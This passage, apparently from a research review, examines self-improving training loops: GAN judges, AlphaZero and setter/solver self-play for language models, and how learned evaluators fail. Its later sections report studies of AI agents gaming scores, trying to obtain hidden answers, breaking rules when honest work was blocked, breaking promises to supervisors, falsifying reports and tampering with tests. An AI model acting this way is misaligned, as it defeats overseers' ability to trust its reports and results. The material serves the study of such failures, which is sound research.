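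With a frozen judge, the small model was exploiting the score after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike the originals. Training stayed stable to the end when the judge kept learning. The largest of the small models scored 52.1 with an outside grader, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat, which fits the idea that the data both anchors the model and limits how well it can do.

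However, an adaptive judge trained only on the newest answers can lose its ability to recognise earlier faults, as Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. When they filled half of each training batch with older comparisons, much like coevolution's hall of fame, the judge's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times, and the resulting models scored 1 to 2 percentage points higher.

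More importantly, a GAN is a zero-sum game, in which the judge gains what the generator loses. Its two update rules are those of the growth model for an improver and a target, with one sign reversed. In the growth model each ability helps the other, but in a GAN one player's progress works against the other, so the two mostly cycle instead of growing. The absence of runaway capability in GANs is therefore no evidence that a research loop with a return path would not run away. A GAN's proposer is also a fixed training rule, so a better generator does not improve it.

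Cooperation between generator and judge is not safer. If both gained from a low fake score, the two numbers would move away from equilibrium by 10 per cent a step instead of 0.5 per cent, compounding as in the growth model, and the judge would no longer correct the generator. Cooperative designs therefore need some other reason for the judge to be accurate. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) rewards a language model for sound reasoning steps that lead to correct answers, and rewards its judge for correctly detecting errors. Checks of the final answers against known solutions anchor the training. The method raised the scores of two small models on a mathematics competition by 7.3 and 10 points over strong baselines.

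The convergence proofs are harder to transfer because they concern gradients near an equilibrium, and nobody has defined a comparable one for a loop that rewrites harnesses and reviewers. Even for language models that train against a judge in the usual way, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves convergence with a penalty but leaves stability at large scale to future work.

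The ceiling does not transfer either, because there is no collection of finished future AI systems for a research loop to imitate. A loop can have an anchor without a ceiling. For example, a kernel's running time on a real chip is a fixed standard that does not require an example of the fastest possible kernel.

The limit on the judge's capacity is the GAN result that applies best to research loops. Arora and colleagues' proof depends on how many distinct judges a network of a given size can represent, not on how the generator trains or whether it competes with the judge. A research loop with a learned evaluator will keep faults that the evaluator cannot detect, even if the target has no access to the evaluator. Premise 4 must therefore require both that the target cannot alter the evaluator and that the evaluator stays accurate for the new kinds of system the loop produces.

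## Self-play: where endless improvement has and has not appeared

Unlike a GAN's generator, which can do no better than match its data, a system that learns by self-play has no examples to match. It practises against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. In board games, this has taken programs far beyond the best human players. Language models trained in a similar way have usually stopped improving much sooner.

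### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learnt chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of the result. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore about 800 continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the rules determine a winner or a draw. Training then moves the network's guess towards the search's choice, π, and its forecast towards the real result, *z*. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it does this by reducing

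(*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p*

A better network lets the same search find better moves, and training on those moves improves the network again. This return path was enough for AlphaZero to overtake Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training on about 5,000 chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a player that gained 100 points a day would multiply its odds against its original self by about 1.8 each day. AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply at first and then flattened, so its improvement slowed even when measured in odds.

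The improvement was also limited to playing the game. AlphaZero got better practice as its opponent improved, but people had written its search and training rule, and neither changed during training. A separate network learnt each game from scratch, and a strong chess network was no better at designing training rules than a weak one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learnt mainly by self-play in AlphaZero's style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was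 too late. Human experts learnt the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Coevolving populations can get trapped in the same kind of cycle. The rules scored every training game correctly, but self-play probably missed the weakness because neither side ever tried the attack. An anchor like the rules guarantees correct results for the games a system plays, but those games may not include the situations an outsider will create.

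Defending KataGo proved difficult. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* After KataGo had trained on positions from the known attack, a new adversary still won 91 per cent of games. After nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders, a new adversary won 81 per cent. A program with a different network design lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

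### A problem-setter and a solver

Mathematics and programming have no opponent to beat, so researchers give language models two roles. A setter writes problems, and a solver attempts them. Many papers call the setter a "proposer", although it proposes problems rather than changes to an AI system. The solver is the system to be improved, and a fixed training rule adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

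The setter usually earns the most for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. A common training method has the solver attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt is above average and the solver learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of this for *G* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

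*p^G* + (1 − *p*)*^G*

Eight attempts will all succeed or all fail less than 1 per cent of the time if the solver has an even chance of success on each, but 66 per cent of the time if its chance is 5 or 95 per cent.

The setter's reward need not peak at exactly 50 per cent. In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), the setter writes questions for an agent that can use a search engine. If *k* of *n* attempts are correct, the setter earns a difficulty reward of (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1), or nothing if *k* is 0 or *n*. Explorer-Zero uses 1 − |2*p* − 1|. With five attempts, the two formulas give the following rewards.

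| Correct attempts | Dr. Zero | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Exactly where the reward peaks may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward in an existing system to peak at 50 per cent, and final accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

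### Code execution and majority votes

They modified Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025. One language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. In each case, a computer can check the answer by running the code. The model can't change the result in either role, so code execution is an anchor.

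R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, followed a few months later and dropped the anchor. Its setter writes mathematics problems without reliable answers. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero also measures difficulty by how often the solver's answers agree. Near-unanimous answers mark a problem as too easy, and the setter gets the highest reward when half the answers match the most common one.

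Suppose a solver always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 11 independent attempts is right about 75 per cent of the time. If it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right about 25 per cent of the time. Voting therefore improves the labels for easier problems but worsens them for harder ones, and R-Zero rewards its setter most for problems on which the vote is least informative. A badly worded problem with no answer can also split the vote and earn the setter a high reward.

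Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's labels with a stronger model's answers and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent in the first iteration to 63 per cent in the third. The setter was producing harder problems, as intended, but the solver was training on more wrong answers.

Code execution prevents this failure but does not ensure that the problems are worth solving. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that Absolute Zero's setter tended to write programs that return their input unchanged. In chess, a position is hard only if it is hard to play. Dineen and colleagues suggest that written problems differ because a setter can learn a few templates that reliably produce errors or disagreement without learning what makes a problem hard.

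### Freezing one side

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested what each role contributes. One model plays both setter and solver. The setter starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, looks up related facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then has to find the answer with a search engine.

The solver first has to answer each question using only the documents that the setter found, mixed with four unrelated ones. This check is meant to prevent unanswerable questions. The unrelated documents block questions that make sense only within the setter's own documents. For example, after reading five biographies, a setter could ask which person was born first, which is easy to answer from those five documents but makes no sense on the open web. Without any check that questions were answerable, the average score on three simpler benchmarks fell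 from 60.0 to 49.5.

Lu and colleagues also trained the model in only one of its roles. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a model with seven billion weights.

| Role that trains | Natural Questions | Bamboogle | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 45.2 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Setter only | 52.4 | 32.0 | 41.7 |
| Both | 54.8 | 54.4 | 49.5 |

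With the setter fixed, the solver soon learnt to answer nearly all of the setter's questions, and its reward levelled off near 0.9. Its accuracy on two benchmarks outside the training game rose at first and then fell, which suggests that it was overfitting to patterns in the setter's questions. When the setter trained too, the solver's reward dipped later in the run because the questions had become harder, but its benchmark scores held up.

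A fixed setter also ran out of useful problems in theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of practice theorems a solver could still learn from declined steadily when the setter stayed frozen. These two results are among the best evidence for the stronger reading of premise 3, that the gains from a constant improver run out altogether. The setter is only part of the improver, but once it stops producing problems the solver can learn from, the fixed training rule can't improve the solver further.

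Freezing the setter can also help. In their study of Absolute Zero, Chae and colleagues measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell during training, but more slowly when the setter role received no updates. They suggest that training one model in two roles doubles the pressure on it. A fixed setter therefore preserved more of the variety a solver needs to discover new solutions, though the setter's problems would eventually become too easy.

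### Two good iterations

Letting both sides learn has often delayed the plateau only briefly. In Dr. Zero's third iteration, the smaller model still improved slightly, but the larger one got worse. *SCOPE*, a self-play method for open-ended work such as research reports and planning, did better. The columns use different benchmarks, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Iteration | Dr. Zero, 3 billion weights | Dr. Zero, 7 billion weights | SCOPE, 8 billion weights |
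|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 43.1 |
| 4 | | | 43.9 |
| 5 | | | 44.4 |
| 6 | | | 44.8 |

Gains from self-play do not appear to compound in Dr. Zero, π-Play or SCOPE. Yue and colleagues report that further iterations of Dr. Zero brought little or no improvement. *π-Play* (2026) also reports only marginal gains after its second iteration. *SCOPE* (2026) kept improving for six iterations from a starting score of 37.7, but its gains shrank from 2.2 points in the second iteration to 0.4 in the sixth.

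One explanation is that the setter is always aiming at a moving target. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove this for a simple model in which the solver's ability is a number φ, a problem's difficulty is a number τ, and the chance of success is

1/(1 + *e*^(τ − φ))

The setter's target is problems that the solver gets right half the time, which happens when their difficulty, τ, equals the solver's ability, φ. Suppose φ is 0 and τ is 0.3. The solver succeeds 43 per cent of the time, so the setter starts making easier problems, which is the right correction for the solver's current ability. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 0.5. It would now solve the old problems 55 per cent of the time, so the setter should have made them harder.

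By the theorem, this reversal always happens when the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability and the setter takes a small enough step. The theorem does not rule out recovery, since the setter can correct itself in the next round. If even the improved solver would solve the problems less than half the time, making them easier is still right.

Fan and colleagues also reran R-Zero and tested every version of the solver on problems from every version of the setter. The third setter's problems were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. With steady progress, each new setter's problems would have been harder. The uneven pattern fits the theorem, though the faulty labels could also have contributed.

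Their remedy, DARC, removes the feedback from solver to setter. The setter first learns to write questions about documents at three levels of difficulty, defined by a fixed model answering correctly 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time. The setter then stays frozen while the solver trains on its questions from easy to hard. The solver answers each question several times with access to the document, and the majority answer becomes the label it is trained to give without the document.

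DARC raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 49.9 to 56.3, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. The documents alone do not explain the advantage, because a conventional self-play method that used the same documents reached 53.9. In other experiments, a frozen setter held the solver back, but those experiments froze an untrained setter, whereas DARC first trains its setter to cover a range of difficulties and then freezes it. DARC's supply of questions is still finite, so improvement over one course of training is not evidence that the gains could continue indefinitely.

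The setter can also start repeating itself. Dineen and colleagues trained a close variant of R-Zero for five iterations and found that most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second. They then blocked a random part of the setter's vocabulary in each batch to stop it repeating the same phrases. Blocking 25 per cent raised the final score of an eight-billion-weight solver from 39.4 to 43.8, compared with 38.9 for the untrained model. The same restriction lowered a four-billion-weight solver's score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15 per cent helped that solver slightly. A lack of variety was limiting the larger model, but blocking words at random is a crude way to add it.

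### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose a more general explanation. A loop can produce any amount of new text, but its next version improves only if the text contains patterns that it can learn and has not already learnt. They measure these patterns with a quantity called epiplexity. Imagine looking for the program *P* that gives the shortest complete description of some data *X*, using a limited amount of computing. The length of the description is

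|*P*| + average of log(1/*P(X)*)

The first part is the length of the program that captures the patterns. The second is what the program cannot predict. A string that repeats one letter needs only a tiny program, which predicts all of it. Random digits also need only a tiny program, because they have no pattern to capture, but much of their content remains unpredictable. A model learns most from data whose best program is long.

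This helps explain how AlphaZero could learn so much without outside data. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work out all the consequences at once. Self-play turned some of those consequences into patterns a network could learn. Similarly, a setter may find it easy to construct a problem that is hard to solve.

Liu and colleagues estimate learnable information by comparing how well a model predicts each piece of data on first seeing it with how well it does after training. They applied this to problems from a small training run modelled on Absolute Zero. The estimates fluctuated sharply over the iterations rather than rising. Problems from more capable setters contained more learnable information. Larger solvers also found more, but only up to a point, perhaps because the largest ones memorised the data.

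For lasting progress, Liu and colleagues recommend that improvements in the solver carry over to the setter and the checker, that the model get more weights or more reasoning time as the material becomes richer, and that the setter look for new outside information suited to the solver's current ability. The measure is new and not yet widely tested, and they acknowledge that some learnable patterns are useless for the task. They use experiments to diagnose a problem, but none is a long run that follows all three recommendations.

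### The longest runs

One of the longest runs reported in detail is the theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues, which lasted 200 rounds. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the setter wrote a related but easier one. The solver attempted both, Lean checked the proofs, and the solver trained on correct proofs of the harder statements.

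The setter's reward was the product of two scores. One favoured difficult statements that the solver could sometimes prove. The other came from a "Guide", a frozen language model that rated how relevant and clearly written each statement was. Because the scores were multiplied, the setter could not make up for an irrelevant statement by making it hard.

Without the Guide, the setter learned to exploit the difficulty score. More than 80 per cent of its statements ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10 per cent of the originals, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these statements than before, which gave it more to train on, but the extra training did not help it prove more of the original theorems. Lean had checked every proof correctly, so the problem was the choice of practice statements.

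The full system, with seven billion weights, eventually proved more of the 3,323 statements than a related model with 671 billion. The larger model had only four attempts at each statement, about 13,000 in all, while the smaller one trained on these same statements over 6.3 million attempts. This is strong evidence that training on a fixed set of problems can make up for smaller size on those problems, but not that the smaller model was generally better at mathematics.

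A better comparison is ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model, without invented problems. Of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in four million attempts, self-play proved almost a tenth after eight million. The extra attempts may explain part of the difference, but self-play was making steady progress on these statements early in the run.

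Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can only make a model more reliable at finding solutions the original model could already produce. In their tests, Absolute Zero's model did better than the original when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original caught up when both had many. Their formal argument applies to solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. Language models give almost any text some probability, however small, so the formal limit may lie far beyond what anyone could find by sampling the original model.

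The theorem-proving run still slowed. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress, which levels off at 67.1 per cent of the statements with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The estimated ceiling varied by 1.1 points when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, so the Guide's 1.6-point effect is only slightly larger than the uncertainty. Both ceilings are well above the one for reinforcement learning alone, but progress was sustained without accelerating.

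J-Zero (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has run for ten iterations on tasks that no program can check. A judge scores the solver's answers and learns along with the setter and solver. The judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For instance, the solver's answer should be better than the setter's because only the solver has practised answering. An answer that combines solutions to several smaller questions should also be better than one written in a single attempt.

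These assumptions were not always right. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, preferred the solver's answer 88 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later. It preferred the combined answer 21 per cent of the time in the first iteration and 70 to 80 per cent late in the run. Examples that favoured the solver's answer were therefore more reliable early on, but those that favoured the combined answer became the more reliable kind as the solver improved.

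Scores rose through all ten iterations with the learning judge. With a frozen judge, they kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with definite answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues started the judge from an existing model that others had trained on human and AI preferences. Each iteration included only 15 training steps for the solver, so the whole run had 150, about as many as Search Self-play.

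Explorer-Zero, from October 2026, applies self-play to longer tasks, such as using several apps to settle a shared bill. The setter explores a simulated environment, chooses a task and carries it out, saving the environment's state at each important step. The solver starts from the same initial state and has to reproduce the final one. If it fails, it earns partial credit for any saved states it reached. Because the setter has already done the task, the task must be possible, and the environment provides the correct outcome.

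After 200 steps of self-play, a model with 30 billion weights completed 59.7 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, up from 25.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by people reached 62.7 per cent, and self-play followed by training on those tasks reached 69.2. Without partial credit and the smaller tasks associated with it, the score was only 45.8 per cent.

A simpler version wrote tasks without exploring and treated the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. It reached 29.5 per cent on AppWorld. On simulated science experiments, a smaller model trained this way fell from 7.0 per cent before training to 4.8 per cent after. These results compare an anchor with a vote more cleanly than Absolute Zero and R-Zero do, although the change in how the setter wrote its tasks also contributed. They do not show whether Explorer-Zero would keep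 improving after 200 steps.

### Sustained gains and collapse

Experiments that change one part of a system at a time suggest that several conditions have to hold at the same time. The solver needs a source of correct answers that does not get worse as the problems get harder. Lean and saved environment states provide such a source, but a majority vote does not. J-Zero shows that a learned judge can work for a while if it keeps improving and its training examples do not depend on its own scores.

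Lean ensured that answers were correct, but it did not stop the setter from writing useless theorems. The setter also needs something to steer it towards problems that matter outside the game. Bailey and colleagues used the unsolved theorems as targets. When they removed both these theorems and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Documents and realistic environments can also steer the setter towards useful problems.

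Finally, the problems have to keep up with the solver, and the solver has to keep trying different approaches. In another version of the theorem-proving run, the training method quickly reduced the variety of the solver's attempts, so it proved each statement either every time or never. The setter then earned no reward and stopped learning. Liu, Qi and colleagues consider growing the model necessary in the long run, but 200 rounds of progress did not require it.

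The feedback from solver to setter is a return path, since a better solver leads the setter to write problems that improve the solver further. In these experiments, the feedback mainly kept useful practice from running out and did not make each round more productive than the last. An open return path can therefore be necessary for lasting gains without causing a runaway, as in the growth model when returns diminish.

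### One set of weights

Many of these setters and solvers have separate names but share weights or a starting model. Absolute Zero and Search Self-play use one set of weights for both roles. R-Zero, Dr. Zero, Explorer-Zero and the theorem-proving system train separate setters and solvers, but start both from the same model. J-Zero's setter and solver also share a starting model, but its judge comes from a different model.

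In Search Self-play, training a model only to set questions improved its answers on Natural Questions more than training it only to solve them. Lu and colleagues think this is because it learnt to use the search engine better. But the setter-trained model's accuracy fell sharply on Bamboogle, which requires several steps of reasoning, so practice in one role can also damage performance in the other.

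Separate weights prevent this direct transfer. In the R-Zero variant with eight billion weights, the setter scored 38.8 on mathematics after training, almost the same as the original model's 38.9. But the two copies still start with the same knowledge and gaps, and a setter cannot easily expose a mistake it would make itself. KataGo's long training against its own copies left such a gap, and an opponent with a different aim found it.

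## How the evaluator fails: gaming and shared errors

The opponent that beat KataGo could not alter it, but found a weakness by trying many ways of playing and keeping those that won. A research loop does much the same when it tries many proposals and keeps those its evaluator scores highly. An evaluator can be wrong even if the target cannot alter it, and a search for high scores will tend to find proposals that score well because of its errors. Premise 4, that an evaluator the target cannot alter keeps the direction of change fixed, does not account for these errors.

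### Selecting for errors

Suppose each candidate's score is its real quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a candidate picked at random, the average error is zero. But picking the highest score tends to favor candidates with positive errors as well as high quality, even when none of them games the evaluator. The best-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 on average, and half of that is error. Its real quality is about 1.8, whereas a loop that could measure quality directly would have found a candidate at about 2.5.

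More generally, if quality has variance *Q* and error has variance *E*, the error makes up this share of the winner's lead:

*E*/(*Q* + *E*)

The share of the winning candidate's lead that comes from test error tends to rise during a run. Once a loop has made the easy improvements, new candidates differ less in quality, but the test is as noisy as before. If the standard deviation of quality were a third that of the errors, 90 per cent of the winner's lead would be error.

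Retesting the winner on fresh tasks exposes this kind of luck, but it may not expose a loophole, which can work every time. Suppose one candidate in 200 happens to use a trick that earns a perfect score, and no candidate without the trick scores as high. A candidate using the trick will win about 5 per cent of searches with 10 candidates, 39 per cent with 100 and 92 per cent with 500. A longer search therefore makes a bad choice more likely when there is a loophole. With only ordinary noise, a longer search still finds better candidates, though their quality rises more slowly than their scores.

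### How often the score and the goal part ways

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, measured this kind of gaming in thousands of runs with three frontier models in five agent designs. The agents repeatedly revised a program and saw its score on a public set of tests, while the researchers also scored it on a held-out set that represented the real goal. The public score improved but the held-out score did not in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up chip kernels and 46.8 per cent of attempts at programming contest problems.

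Reward hacking in this sense became more common as runs got longer, appearing in 26.4 per cent of runs after 10 steps and 57.8 per cent after 100. Selection on errors would produce this pattern. The definition covers accidental overfitting as well as deliberate cheating, so the figures don't show how often an agent meant to deceive. Intent matters less for the direction of a loop, because a loop that relied on the public score would keep the change either way.

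*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation designed to withstand deliberate cheating. A coding agent gets 12 or 24 hours to write another agent for tasks such as mathematics or software repair. It can use a scoring service to test the new agent on practice tasks, but the answers stay on a separate system. The final test tasks are locked with a password that is released only after development time ends. An AI auditor then reads the records of each run.

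The auditor flagged five of the 117 runs, some for trying to get the correct answers. None of the five raised its test score this way, and two scored below 7 per cent. Separating write access therefore worked here, at least against the attempts the auditor noticed.

The study also suggests that an improver may cheat when it has no other way to raise the score, even if it would refuse a request to cheat. When Lu and colleagues openly told the models to look for weaknesses in the evaluation, the models nearly always refused. The researchers then withheld the access key that the new agent needed to run, which made the task almost impossible to do honestly, and seven of eight runs broke the rules.

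### Adapting to a grader without touching it

A target can also learn what its evaluator rewards and act on it. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues what developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

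They worked with copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader favoured some behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, favoured the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The measure is

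(rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership does not) − (rate when leadership favours it and the grader does not)

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with their grader more as training went on, regardless of who disagreed with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Most of the tests concerned harmless points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

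In a higher-stakes test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking its word. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

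The late copy already broke its promise about that often before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though leadership now supposedly preferred a finished task. So it could behave honestly, but did so mainly when it thought honesty would earn a higher score. The model showed the same pattern in a second test, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

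Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learnt to cheat by changing the tests. On one style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, which suggests the models had learnt to seek the grader's approval in general, not just to use a few tricks.

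The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model on mostly short tasks, and the growth was less clear on two of the four main coding tests. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the result bears directly on premise 4, because the models needed only a belief about the grader, not access to it. Selection by score could not remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks.

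### What a panel of judges is worth

An obvious remedy for an unreliable evaluator is to use several judges and follow the majority. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Their errors are correlated if one judge is more likely to be wrong about a case when another is wrong about it too.

Let each judge's error have variance *v*, and let every pair of judges have correlation ρ. The average of *k* such errors has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. With *n* independent judges, it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

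*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers on three tests. In two, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. Each test had 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the majority label counted as correct.

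| | MNLI (sentence pairs) | SNLI (sentence pairs) | AlphaNLI (explanations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Independent judges the panel is worth | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

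On two of the tests, the best judge alone did clearly better than the full panel of nine. On the first, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about one time in eleven. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

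Item difficulty explains little of this, because Kohli controlled for how much the human annotators disagreed. Part of it comes from a shared bias towards seeing contradictions. On the items that every judge got wrong, about half the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where there was none. The judges are older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would not necessarily be more independent. The panel was worth little more on the test where it was right 89 per cent of the time than on the one where it was right 72 per cent.

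*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent judges, a somewhat better figure. Two judges built from the same Qwen model, differing only in their random training seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, ten judges would be worth about 2.3 independent judges at the higher correlation and about 3.2 at the lower. Using different models therefore adds roughly one independent judge to a panel of ten, and most of the overlap in errors remains.

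### Judges that resemble what they judge

A judge can also make the same errors as the system it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had leading models mark other models' answers and compared the marks with the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers it marked as wrong.

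The second error may be the more serious one for a research loop. Suppose a judge has the right answers to 80 of 100 questions and wrong answers to the other 20. One candidate answers 90 correctly, including the 80 the judge has right. The judge marks its other ten correct answers wrong, so it scores at most 90, and less if its own ten mistakes differ from the judge's. Another candidate gets the same 80 right and repeats the judge's mistakes on the rest, so it scores 100. The loop keeps this worse candidate, and any later version that corrects one of the shared mistakes loses a point. The judge has stayed fixed, as premise 4 requires, and so has the direction of change, but the loop moves towards the judge's answers rather than the correct ones.

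Training can create this resemblance. In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues found that language models used as judges favoured smaller models trained on data written by a related model, an effect they called "preference leakage". It occurred when the judge and the data writer were the same model, when one had inherited from the other through training, and when both belonged to the same family. An agent that writes practice material for a target can therefore raise the target's score with a related judge without improving the target. In Anthropic's experiment with ten alignment failures, the ban on training data from the agent itself or larger models would have prevented this.

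Traits can even pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 per cent. Misaligned behaviour passed through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

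The reason is easiest to see for very small changes. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount Δ. On any inputs at all, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of numbers that says how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

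Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the data are about. Models with different starting weights have no such guarantee, because the same change in weights does different things in each.

These experiments did not involve a research loop, but the same conditions can arise in one. If a company trains its next evaluator on a target's verified records, and the two descend from the same model, the evaluator might pick up the target's traits along with its skills, even if the target has no permission to edit the evaluator. Checking the content of each record would not catch this.

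### Judging what nobody can measure

Researchers make many decisions before there is anything to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains the 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt confident and the proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

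The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and nearly all the models were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks, so a strong agent is not necessarily a good judge of research proposals.

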